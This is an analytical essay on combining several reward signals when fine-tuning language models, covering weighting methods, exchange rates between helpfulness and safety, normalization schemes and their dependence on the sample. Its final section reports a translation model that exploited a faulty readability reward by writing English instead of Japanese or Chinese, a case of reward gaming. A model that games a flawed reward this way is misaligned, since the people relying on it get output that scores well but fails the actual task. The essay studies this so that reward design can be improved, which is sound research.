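Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows what can happen when weights are set without regard to the range of each criterion. A car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900, and the Accord is the best on everything except price. If we rescale each criterion so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10, and keep the same weights, the Cavalier wins with 7.0, ahead of the Saturn with 4.1 and the Accord with 3.0. (The article prints the Accord's score as 0.3, but its own figures give 3.0.) The $200 between the most expensive and the cheapest car now has a weight of 0.7, while the 3 points between the best and worst performance, on a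 scale of 10, have a weight of 0.1. These weights imply that the buyer would give up those 3 points to save $29. When Monat reduces the weight on price to 0.18 to reflect its narrow range, the Accord wins easily.

People are often asked which criterion is more important without being given the range of each, even when much depends on the answer. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) quotes the official description of an exercise for choosing the weights in US organ allocation. Participants see pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decide which is more important, all else being equal. The description omits the size of the difference in distance, which could be 50 miles or 1,000.

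### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the designer compares improvements over stated ranges. She first fixes a worst and a best level for each criterion, for example 0 and 10 for helpfulness and 0 and 1 for safety. She then imagines an answer at the worst level on both and decides which criterion she would rather raise to its best level. If she chooses safety, she gives that improvement, or swing, 100 points and rates the other one against it. If raising helpfulness from 0 to 10 seems four fifths as valuable, it gets 80 points. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.56 for safety and 0.44 for helpfulness, which she applies to scores rescaled over the same ranges.

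Her exchange rate follows from the points and the ranges:

(100/1) / (80/10) = 12.5

so one safety point is worth 12.5 helpfulness points. Had she given both swings 100 points, the rate would have been 10, as it was under min–max normalization with equal weights. Equal weights on normalized scores are thus a claim that the two swings are equally valuable, which may be true but needs somebody to consider it.

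If all the available answers had safety scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the safety swing would be only a fifth as large. If equal steps in safety are equally valuable, the designer should then give that swing 20 points instead of 100. If she kept it at 100, the exchange rate would rise to 62.5, although her view of safety hadn't changed.

### Break-even rates

A designer who finds it hard to state a rate can start by asking which rates would change the decision. For two answers that each beat the other on one criterion, the break-even rate is the helpfulness lost by switching, divided by the safety gained. The five responses to one prompt that we discussed at the start have four such pairs, if we count the equally bad T and U as one:

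| Switch | Helpfulness lost | Safety gained | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R to P | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| R to Q | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| P to Q | 6 | 0.5 | 12 |
| R to T or U | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |

R is therefore the best answer if a safety point is worth less than 2 helpfulness points, P is best between 2 and 12, and Q is best above 12. The raw sum has a rate of 1, so R scores highest. Min–max normalization has a rate of 10, which puts P first, and z-scoring has a rate of 13.7, which puts Q first. The choice between P and Q depends on whether half a point of safety is worth 6 points of helpfulness, and using any of these methods settles that question without anyone having considered it.

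Our designer's swing weighting gave a rate of 12.5, which puts Q barely ahead of P. She can check this rate by reading the two answers. If she clearly prefers P, her points were slightly wrong and she should revise them.

To choose one answer, she only needs to know which interval contains her rate. Training requires a more precise rate, because the size of each advantage depends on the rate even when the winner stays the same. P ranks first at rates of both 3 and 11.5, but at 3 training reinforces R almost as strongly as P, while at 11.5 R's total is below the group's average, so training makes R less likely. Break-even rates also differ between prompts, so over thousands of prompts even a small change in the rate will reverse some rankings.

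### Inferring the rate from comparisons

People can reveal a rate without naming a number. A designer who prefers P to R has a rate above 2, and if she also prefers P to Q, her rate is below 12. Zilberstein and colleagues applied this idea to six objectives of the US system for allocating donor hearts, including the years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, and the distance that hearts travel. Respondents repeatedly chose between two hypothetical sets of results for the whole system. Each answer ruled out every combination of weights that would have favoured the other option, and an algorithm chose questions that would narrow the remaining combinations quickly.

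The 26 people who completed the survey needed about 40 comparisons each. On average they gave a weight of 0.37 to life years, over a range from 5 to 22 years, 0.28 to waiting-list survival, over a range from 50 to 100 percent, and 0.04 to distance, over a range of 1,000 miles. Dividing each weight by its range and comparing the results gives the exchange rates. One more year of life per heart is worth about 3.9 percentage points of survival on the waiting list, or roughly 500 miles of travel. A surgeon or a patient could dispute these rates, which is hard to do with a bare weight of 0.37.

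Each respondent then answered ten more questions. The fitted weights predicted 76 percent of the answers, or 80 percent excluding those where the respondent found the options too close to call. Half the respondents had also explained some of their choices in writing. Language models that read these explanations predicted at most 79 percent of that group's answers, compared with 82 percent for the weighted sum. A weighted sum therefore describes these preferences reasonably well, though it gets about one answer in five wrong.

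Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to train an allocation policy and tested it on historical data. The policy scored 0.441, against 0.308 for the current US rules and 0.466 for the best allocation possible with hindsight. They report that the new policy reaches 95 percent of the optimum and the current rules 66 percent, but these ratios depend on where each scale has its zero. The new policy closes 84 percent of the gap between the current rules and the optimum, which is a more robust measure.

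They also argue for asking people about the results of the whole system instead of individual decisions, because asking which patient should get a heart mixes up the goal with the means of reaching it. A language model developer could similarly ask people to compare two models, one of which answers fewer dangerous requests but refuses more harmless ones.

### Fitting weights to a required ranking

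OpenAI researchers used a related approach to train models to refuse dangerous requests without becoming overcautious. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start with a reward model that judges only helpfulness. A second language model estimates the probability of simple statements about each output, for instance that it contains an apology or that it criticizes the user. The total reward for an output y is

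R(y) = R_help(y) + w₁φ₁(y) + … + w_Nφ_N(y)

where each φ is one of these probabilities, or a combination of several, and the weights w are initially unknown.

To find them, the researchers wrote down how outputs should rank. If the model should refuse a request, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and an answer that complies ranks last. They generated four outputs for each of about 6,700 prompts and chose the weights that minimize the average of

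max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

over all pairs in which a should rank above b. The penalty vanishes only when the better output leads by at least one point. Because the helpfulness score is part of R, the fitted weights take its scale into account, and nobody has to compute a standard deviation.

A ranking usually allows a range of exchange rates. In the example with five responses, let the total be helpfulness plus w times safety, and suppose the designer requires P to beat both R and Q. The penalties are zero for any w from 4 to 10. If she also requires Q to beat R, the range narrows to between 8 and 10. The ranking doesn't determine which w to use within that range, so the choice has to be made some other way. Mu and colleagues use weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and would favour the lower end here.

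They also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave the best class of outputs a score of 1, the worst −1 and the others values in between, either as they stood or multiplied by 10. The results for a medium-sized model were as follows. (The appendix prints two of its column headings in reverse, as its discussion makes clear.)

| Weights | Outputs without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
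|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Set by hand, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% |

The fitted weights led to fewer needless refusals but more disallowed content. Whether that is an improvement depends on another exchange rate, which is how many points of compliance a point of safety is worth. Going from the fitted weights to the largest hand-set ones gains 4.1 percentage points in safety and loses 6.0 in compliance, so a designer should prefer the hand-set weights if they think a point of safety is worth more than about 1.5 points of compliance. The paper's summary score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, slightly favours the fitted weights.

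### Measuring rewards against a reference

Wang and colleagues try to give the scores a shared meaning before adding them. For each criterion they choose a reference output that is good enough, and they replace the reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference's score on the same prompt and σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model. The value σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that annotators would prefer the output to the reference. Subtracting r_ref also cancels the arbitrary constant that a learned head may add on each prompt.

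Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if judgments on the two criteria are independent for a given output, the sum is the log-probability that the output beats both references. In the earlier example with helpfulness and harmlessness, the response that beats each reference 90 percent of the time gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The response that beats them 45 and 99 percent of the time had the same raw sum but gets only about 0.45.

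There is no longer a single exchange rate. If an output beats the reference with probability p, a small increase in its raw score raises u by 1 − p times as much. For the balanced response, a point of helpfulness and a point of harmlessness are worth the same. For the other response, helpfulness is worth 0.55/0.01, or 55 times as much as harmlessness, because it is already almost certain to beat the reference on the latter. (Gating, which pays out one reward only when another has passed a threshold, is a blunter way to avoid a fixed rate.)

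Somebody still has to choose the references, and Wang and colleagues say that this choice acts as a weight. If an output is exactly as good as both references, the two criteria count equally. If we then lower the helpfulness reference by two points, the output beats it 88 percent of the time, and a point of helpfulness is worth only about a quarter as much as a point of harmlessness. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on both criteria, they first tried weighted sums of the raw rewards and found that a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness worked best. They then set a fairly demanding helpfulness reference, at about the 75th percentile of the starting model's outputs, so that helpfulness would again count for somewhat more than harmlessness.

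The transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum. But Wang and colleagues measured success by how often an output scored above the starting model's median on both criteria, which is exactly what the transformation is designed to achieve. Someone who would accept a slightly unhelpful answer in return for a much safer one would want a different measure.

### Do people adjust their weights to the range?

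If people ignored ranges when they stated weights, their judgments would be a poor basis for a rate. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and found that, with both methods used, people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. Monat reports an average of 0.34 for these results, on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment.

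The exchange rate people give depends partly on how they are asked, and the method can change the answer considerably. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods experimentally. According to Monat, people scored 0.12 on the index when they rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when asked about explicit trade-offs. Fischer's explanation is that people take more account of ranges the more a task makes them compare values across criteria. A drawback of the trade-off questions was that they led people to give more weight to the most important criterion than the other two methods did.

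Even an index of 0.62 may not be enough to change the choice. Monat calculates that it would reduce the car buyer's weight on price from 0.7 to 0.51. With those weights the Cavalier still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9.

A more charitable interpretation is that people do have ranges in mind, but not the experimenter's. In *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and then changed the alternatives. They concluded that the students were thinking of plausible ranges and saw no reason to revise their weights after a fairly artificial change. Monat builds on this idea. Since people dislike changing their weights, he recommends keeping the weights and fixing the scales. For three televisions priced between $5,050 and $5,200, a buyer might give 0 to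 a price of $6,000 and 10 to $4,000, based on her experience of the market. The three then score between 4.0 and 4.75 on price instead of between 0 and 10.

This resembles range normalization, except that the limits reflect what the buyer considers terrible or excellent. But choosing those limits also involves a judgment about the rate. If she changed the limits to $3,000 and $7,000 and kept the same weights, each dollar would count half as much. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights for ranges the experimenters specified.

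The experiments show that judged rates can be badly wrong, which is a reason to check them against concrete choices, but the experiments don't show that a statistic would do better. With fixed weights and min–max normalization over each rollout group, the ranges change from prompt to prompt but the weights don't, which corresponds to an index of 0.

### Scores without a familiar unit

Hardly anyone can picture 0.3 points on a learned safety head the way a buyer can picture $100. Monat describes an experiment by Beattie and Baron that used made-up scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which respondents could not connect with anything they knew. Although range had no effect on people's weights in Beattie and Baron's other five experiments, it mattered a good deal in this one. They thought the effect reasonable, because the range was relevant information about what the scores meant.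 A designer who looks only at reward scores is in a similar position, and may well treat a wide range as a sign of high stakes when it only reflects the head's arbitrary scale.

She can avoid this by judging outputs instead of points. If she reads P and Q and says which one the model should give, her choice, combined with the heads' scores for the two answers, puts a limit on the rate. Similarly, the heart study's algorithm worked with scores from 0 to 1, but respondents saw years, miles and numbers of deaths. Reading the outputs can also show a designer where the safety head's scores differ from her own judgment, as when it scores two answers 0.4 and 0.6 and she can't see any difference in safety between them.

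Whole outputs also differ in ways the heads don't measure, though. She might prefer P for its friendlier tone, and the inferred rate would then misrepresent her view of safety. Using many varied comparisons reduces this problem, as long as tone doesn't correlate with one of the criteria.

### Who does the judging

If the rate expresses someone's values, it matters whose they are. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on which requests the model should refuse and how, and their paper does not cover how to reach that agreement. Their fitting procedure then turns the agreed policy into numbers, regardless of who wrote it.

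The participants in the heart study came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. They disagreed considerably about the weight on waiting-list survival, which averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Another 22 people dropped out before finishing, typically after only a few questions. Patients on the waiting list might have given different answers, and the method doesn't determine whose answers should count.

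Combining the answers also requires normalizing across people. In their main account of the averaging, Zilberstein and colleagues scale each respondent's six weights so that their squares add up to 1. The weights of someone who cares equally about all six objectives then total 2.45, while those of someone who cares about only one total 1. They mention that each person's weights could be made to add up to 1 instead. Everyone's utility would then run from 0, for the worst level on every objective, to 1, for the best level on every objective. Averaging these utilities is relative utilitarianism if both extremes are among the options.

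## Whether the exchange rate depends on what is in the sample

Every statistical rule gives results that depend on which options are on the list, which is awkward for the view that normalization finds the correct exchange rate. If a safety point really is worth 10 helpfulness points, that figure should change only when helpfulness, safety or the heads that score them change. Adding an answer to the rollout group changes none of these, but it can change the exchange rate that a statistical rule sets.

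### An answer nobody would choose

Suppose that the helpfulness head can also give negative scores, and that the policy produces a sixth response, V, in addition to the five from the start. V is rambling nonsense and scores −10 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety. Nobody would choose it, because T and U are just as safe and more helpful.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Min–max, without V | Min–max, with V | Z-score, without V | Z-score, with V |
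|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| P | 9 | 0.5 | **1.4** | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 1.3 | **1.65** | **1.26** | **1.88** |
| T, U | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.30 |
| V | −10 | 0.5 | | 0.50 | | −1.80 |

Adding V widens the range of helpfulness from 10 to 20, so under min–max normalization a safety point is worth 20 helpfulness points instead of 10. The break-even rate between P and Q is 12, so Q now wins, although neither answer has changed. The useless answers T and U now tie with R, the most helpful one. Under z-scoring, the rate rises from 13.7 to 23.1. Q already won before V was added, but T and U now score higher than R. The raw sum ranks the first five responses as before.

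Independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids such reversals. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026), Arrow called the rule of adding utilities scaled from 0 to 1 "extremely unsatisfactory" because options like V can affect its result. Dhillon and Mertens's weaker axiom permits this. They also assume that the set contains everyone's best and worst conceivable options from the start, so it would already include V.

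Reversals of this kind also occur in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models on a benchmark with 57 subjects by averaging their ranks for accuracy, response time and response length. On high school world history, Claude-3-Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 in a field of 15 models. When the researchers added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 overtook Claude-3-Opus. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude-3-Opus fell in the ranking for speed. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

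A better statistic would not remove the dependence on the sample. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no normalization can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives if it also respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one utility function dictate the result. This is closely related to results by Arrow and Sen. MO-GRPO gives the same advantages however a head is scaled, which Ichihara and colleagues count as a strength. But an algorithm that ignores a head's unit can measure the size of a difference only against other differences in the sample. The raw sum avoids this by using the units as given, which is what the engineers objected to.

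Designers can at least limit the effect of outliers. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces z-scores with a scale based on the logarithms of the gaps between neighbouring scores. This reduces the effect of a very large gap, like the one between V and the rest, but doesn't eliminate it.

### Leaving out the dominated answers

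Gonczarowski and Segev propose a more principled way to stop options like V from having any influence, which is to measure each person's range over only the undominated options. An option is dominated if some other option, or a lottery over options, is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Their derivation uses six axioms, including a restricted version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, removing options must not change the differences in value between those that remain, provided that each person's best option and worst undominated option are as good for them as before. If the axiom instead refers to each person's worst option overall, the same approach leads to relative utilitarianism.

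In the example, only R, P and Q are undominated. Their helpfulness ranges from 3 to 10 and their safety from 0 to 1, so a safety point is worth 7 helpfulness points with or without V. P scores highest at 1.36, while R and Q both score 1.

R and Q tie because, with two heads, the most helpful undominated answer is always the least safe, and the safest is always the least helpful. Each therefore gets 1 on one head and 0 on the other, so the proposal treats the two ends of any trade-off as equally good. A designer who thinks R is far too dangerous to tie with Q has to add a weight.

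An undominated answer can also be one that nobody would choose. Suppose that Q scored 0.99 for safety and that V were a bare refusal scoring 1, still with −10 for helpfulness. V would be undominated because it would be the safest answer, by 0.01. The range of helpfulness would again be 20, and Q would win instead of P. The restriction also excludes fewer outputs as the number of heads grows. If the scores on different heads are unrelated, an average of about 2.7 of eight outputs are not dominated by any other single output with two heads, and about 6.7 with five.

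### What other options reveal about intensity

Some economists think Arrow's condition is too strict, because where people rank a third option can show how strongly they feel about the other two. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example with 100 voters, of whom 45 rank x first, z second and y last, and 55 rank y first, x second and z last. The Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, so x beats y by 245 to 210. If the 45 voters move z below y, then y beats x by 255 to 245, although nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

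Maskin defends this reversal. Voters who put z between x and y probably see a wider gap between the two than voters who put z below both. He therefore proposes a weaker condition that lets the ranking of x and y depend on how many options each voter places between them.

Maskin's condition would not let V reverse the order of P and Q, because V does not score between them on either head. It does permit the reversal caused by Llama-2, which came between the other two models on speed. But Maskin tries to infer intensity from rankings alone, while the benchmark recorded response times in seconds, so we can measure how much slower Claude-3-Opus is without including Llama-2.

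Reward heads also output numbers. If those numbers have no stable unit, a wide spread of scores may be the best available evidence that a difference of 6 points is small, which gives the argument from intensity some support. But V mostly shows how bad the policy's answers can get, which has little bearing on how P compares with Q.

### Rare passes and rare failures

A pass-or-fail head cannot give an extreme score. Its scores have a range of 1 in any group with both passes and failures, so under min–max normalization a pass on one such head is always worth the same as a pass on another. Under z-scoring, the exchange rate depends on how common passes are on each head.

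Suppose a share p of the outputs fail. The mean reward is then 1 − p, and the variance is

(1 − p) · p² + p · (1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

so a pass gets √(p/(1 − p)) and a failure gets −√((1 − p)/p), as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) also derives. The gap between them is

1/√(p(1 − p))

When a pass/fail reward is divided by its standard deviation, the gap between a pass and a failure is 2.0 if half the outputs fail, 3.3 if 10 percent fail and 10.1 if 1 percent fail. Swapping the pass and failure rates doesn't change the gap.

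Small groups limit the gap. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that in a group of at most 16 with mixed results, the standard deviation is at least 0.24, so the gap is at most about 4.1. With eight outputs, the limit is 3.0. If 1 percent of outputs are unsafe, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no unsafe output, and the safety head has no influence on those groups whatever its weight. In a batch of 1,024 outputs, a single failure produces a gap of 32.

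A wide gap also doesn't mean that the head dominates training, because a rare result affects few outputs. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that the total push from the passes, and likewise from the failures, is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). This push is a fifth as large with 1 percent failures as with 50 percent. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would be proportional to p(1 − p), and the push with 1 percent failures would be only a twenty-fifth as large as with 50 percent. Z-scoring thus makes rare results count for more than they otherwise would, though balanced results still have a greater total effect.

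*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes the same effect as a change in the training objective. If s is the success rate on a prompt, GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward approximately maximizes the average of arcsin(√s) instead of the average of s. With separate normalization and large groups, the arcsine applies to each head separately. Raising safety from 98 to 99 percent on a prompt then counts as much as raising correctness from 50 to about 54 percent. A designer may want this if the last few unsafe answers are serious, but the same weighting would apply to a head that checks for a final full stop.

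The formula also explains why a brief, wrong answer beat two correct, long ones by 0.73 to 0.42 in the earlier case, since only one of the four outputs was brief. If one of the two correct outputs had been brief and wrong instead, brevity would have been more common than correctness. The original brief output would then get 0.42 and the remaining correct one 0.73, reversing their order although neither output had changed. One could defend the extra weight on rare successes as a way to teach the policy a rare skill quickly, but that argument would apply equally to a skill of no value.

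### Different rates on different prompts

Olaleye and colleagues showed that normalizing with group statistics divides each head's weight by that head's standard deviation on the prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with a single reward. One group has scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After z-scoring, both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so a difference of 0.05 in the second group counts as much as a difference of 0.5 in the first.

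With two rewards, rates that differ between prompts can make the policy worse. Suppose a safety point is worth 5 helpfulness points on one prompt and 20 on another. On the first prompt, training favours a change that gains 6 helpfulness points and loses 1 safety point. On the second, it favours a change that gains 1 safety point and loses 19 helpfulness points. Together, the two changes leave total safety the same and lower total helpfulness by 13 points. No constant rate would favour both changes, since the first requires a rate below 6 and the second a rate above 19.

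Normalizing moral theories within each decision can lead to cycles, as we saw, and normalizing case by case can also misrepresent the stakes. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* considers normalizing separately for each possible size of the universe. Total utilitarianism then gets less weight in large universes and more in small ones, although it implies that more is at stake in the large ones.

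Defenders of group statistics can reply that scores may not be comparable between prompts either. A learned head may add a different constant on each prompt, but that constant cancels when we compute gains and losses. A more serious problem is that a point may represent different amounts of safety on different prompts. If annotators are more erratic about medical answers than about recipes, equal differences in safety will produce smaller differences in score on the medical prompts. The 13-point loss would then be a sum of points of different sizes, and it might not be a real loss.

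This is a fair objection to insisting on one rate for a learned head. It is much weaker for rule-based heads, because a token or a failed test is the same thing on every prompt. It also gives no reason to think that 5 and 20 are the right rates. Dividing by the group's standard deviation corrects the units only if the quality of the answers varies by the same amount on every prompt, and eight answers to an easy question may hardly differ. Much of the spread in their rewards is then noise, which the division magnifies. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a prompt's normalized update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

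### Rates that drift during training

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that the best policy for each GRPO step depends on the mean and variance of the previous policy's rewards. With several reward heads, the current policy's rewards therefore partly determine the exchange rates for its next update.

Suppose that half of all outputs are correct and half are safe, and that the designer z-scores each head over a large batch. A safe answer is then worth as much as a correct one. If safety improves to 99 percent while correctness stays at 50, the gap between the normalized scores of safe and unsafe answers rises from 2 to 10.1. A safe answer becomes worth about five correct ones, although nobody decided that safety should matter more.

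With group statistics, a head that the policy has nearly mastered gives no training signal in most groups, because every output in the group gets the same reward. *SEVA* (2026), which trains an agent to verify facts, reports that the average standard deviation within groups fell to about 0.05 after 350 steps of GRPO. With a pass-or-fail reward and eight outputs, a group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, so an average of 0.05 means that in most groups the outputs all passed or all failed.

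Adding the rewards before normalizing keeps the exchange rate constant, but each head's influence still changes with its variance. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) therefore recommends looking at a reward's variance throughout training. A reward for progress, for example, varies most while the agent is learning, so it can distort training even if its variance has almost disappeared by the end.

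### Counting the same criterion twice

The exchange rate depends on which heads are summed as well as which outputs are sampled. Duplicating one of two uncorrelated, z-scored heads raises that head's correlation with the total from 0.71 to 0.89 and lowers the other's to 0.45.

Heads usually overlap only partly. Olaleye and colleagues calculate that a z-scored head's covariance with the total is its own weight plus every other head's weight times the correlation between the two heads. If a length head has a weight of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 with an accuracy head whose weight is 1, its covariance with the total is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. In their tool-calling experiments, they estimate that overlap would account for 34 percent of the variance of a batch-normalized sum with two heads and 57 percent with four. Gating caused much of the overlap, because all the secondary rewards dropped to zero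 whenever the accuracy reward did.

Olaleye et al. and Bai et al. both respond by whitening the rewards, or transforming them so they are no longer correlated. Bai et al. keep a running estimate of the correlations because these shift as the policy changes, so whitening adds another way in which the exchange rates depend on the sample.

Even after whitening, a criterion has more influence on the combined reward if it is duplicated. If two of three reward heads are nearly identical, the third is unrelated to them and all the weights are 1, the combined reward has a correlation of about 0.82 with each copy and 0.58 with the third head. With one copy deleted, the correlation would be about 0.71 with each remaining head.

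Unequal weights can have a stranger effect. For two heads with weights a and b, where a is larger, Olaleye and colleagues prove that whitening reverses the lighter one if their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening makes the second criterion's weight negative when the correlation between the two criteria exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights after whitening are 2.94 and −2.01, so training penalizes success on the second criterion.

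Olaleye and colleagues advise designers to merge near-duplicate heads or leave them unwhitened. But two heads can be highly correlated without measuring the same thing. Correct answers might tend to be polite because the current policy is good at both or at neither, and a designer could still value correctness and politeness separately. The designer therefore has to decide whether two correlated heads represent one criterion or two.

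### Which outputs to measure

V's effect on the exchange rate depends on which outputs the statistics are computed from. With z-scoring, adding V to the original five responses raises the rate from 13.7 to 23.1. In a batch of 1,024 outputs that otherwise vary like those five, adding V raises it by only about half a percent. A larger sample doesn't reduce the effect under min–max normalization. One output like V still doubles the range of helpfulness, and it now does so for every prompt in the batch.

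| Source of the statistics | Effect of V on the z-score rate | Same rate on every prompt | Same rate throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout group | 13.7 becomes 23.1 | No | No |
| Batch | Rises by about 0.5% | Within each step | No |
| Frozen dataset | None, if V appears later | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed reference values | None | Yes | Yes |

None of these choices removes the extra influence of a duplicated head.

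Group statistics also depend on the size of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates that, for a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, dividing by the standard deviation shifts the probabilities that training settles on by up to 0.19. The shift does not consistently grow or shrink as the group gets larger.

Batch statistics give every prompt in a step the same exchange rate, so the loss of 13 helpfulness points can't occur within that step. For a single reward, *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that dividing by one number across the whole batch leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas divisors that vary by prompt undermine its guarantee that training converges. Experiments with a single total reward have given mixed results on how much this matters in practice. Liu and colleagues found in *Part I* that dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better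 than dividing by the group's, while *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference.

A learned head's influence also depends on how one computes the batch's standard deviation. *TRiMS* (2026) computes it over all the rewards in the batch. Suppose a head's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, but the head adds a different arbitrary constant on each prompt, and these constants have a standard deviation of 3. The batch's standard deviation is then √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, so the head has less than a third of the influence it would have without the constants. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a variant of REINFORCE++ that avoids this by subtracting each group's mean before computing the batch's standard deviation.

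A frozen dataset stops the rate from drifting, but the rate then depends on the prompts and starting model the developer used. If 1 percent of the starting model's outputs are unsafe, the gap between safe and unsafe answers stays at 10.1 for the whole run, even if half of the outputs later become unsafe. With a starting model that produced 10 percent unsafe outputs, the gap would have stayed at 3.3.

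Fixed reference values don't depend on the sample. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* subtracts the group's mean and multiplies the result by 6 on every prompt, so the top advantage is 3 in the group with the wide spread and 0.3 in the group with the narrow spread, instead of 1.22 in both. With several heads, each needs its own constant, like the reference values that Rownak and colleagues chose for their engine's costs. These constants don't change when V appears in the sample, because someone has decided in advance what difference in helpfulness should count as large.

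## What separate normalization changes in the trained model

Normalizing each reward separately, instead of normalizing their sum, can change a trained model so much that in one experiment it determined whether a translation model still wrote Japanese. Most head-to-head comparisons favour separate normalization, but for different reasons, and comparing the models' raw reward totals helps to tell these reasons apart. Training on summed rewards is meant to maximize the raw total. If the model trained on the sum reaches a higher raw total than the separately normalized model but gives worse outputs, the training worked but the target was wrong, because of either the exchange rate or a faulty reward head. If the separately normalized model reaches the higher raw total, training on the sum did not maximize the total as intended, and a different exchange rate can't be the whole explanation.

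### English instead of Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models with about 3 billion parameters each to translate English into Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and jReadability, an estimate of how easy a Japanese text is to read. To judge overall quality, they used GPT-4o-mini to compare each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training, so a win rate of 50 percent means no improvement. Each cell below gives accuracy, readability and win rate.

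| Method | Sarashina | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.66 / 0.70 / 50% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 50% | 0.65 / 0.67 / 50% |
| Normalized sum | 0.62 / 0.86 / 66.0% | 0.65 / 0.74 / 53.0% | 0.60 / 0.90 / 35.6% |
| Sum without division by σ | 0.67 / 0.73 / 68.4% | 0.67 / 0.66 / 69.6% | 0.63 / 0.77 / 42.6% |
| Separate normalization | 0.69 / 0.76 / 76.8% | 0.67 / 0.67 / 88.8% | 0.66 / 0.69 / 68.8% |

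Normalizing the sum raised readability and lowered accuracy on all three models. With Llama, some outputs were no longer in Japanese. Given a sentence about technology and working from home, the model wrote a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The model trained with separate normalization wrote Japanese that scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. The raw totals are 1.56 and 1.09, so the English text scores higher overall unless a point of accuracy is worth more than about 4.9 points of readability.

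Training on the normalized sum gives a higher average raw total than separate normalization for all three models. For Llama, the totals are 1.50 and 1.35. The problem is the raw total itself as a target, because it counts an accuracy point the same as a readability point. On average, separate normalization gains Llama 0.06 accuracy points and loses it 0.21 readability points, so it is better only if an accuracy point is worth more than 3.5 readability points (0.21/0.06).

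It isn't clear that separate normalization sets a rate that high. On the test set, the standard deviation of Llama's readability scores is 2.4 to 3.4 times that of its accuracy scores, depending on the kind of text. These figures describe variation across sentences, not within rollout groups, but they suggest a rate of about three readability points for one accuracy point. At that rate, the English paraphrase would still score higher than the Japanese sentence. Perhaps the course of training matters more than the final comparison. If readability has less influence from the start, the policy may never produce enough English for training to reinforce it.

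A readability head that gives English text 0.99 is also broken for this purpose, and an experiment on Chinese shows how much of the damage it caused. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama to translate into Chinese, using a readability scorer that accepts many languages. With the normalized sum, 68.7 percent of outputs were not Chinese, compared with 14.7 percent before training and 5.6 percent with separate normalization. The win rates were 33.2 percent for the sum and 71.7 percent for separate normalization. When the researchers heavily penalized any output that was not Chinese, the share of such outputs fell to about 1 percent under both methods, and the win rates became 71.5 percent for the sum and 74.0 percent for separate normalization.

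Repairing the head reduced the gap from 38.5 points to 2.5, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance with about 1,000 test segments. Separate normalization is still somewhat useful as a precaution, because designers don't always know about a loophole in advance. But it limits the harm from a faulty head by limiting that head's influence, and it would limit a sound head's influence just as much.

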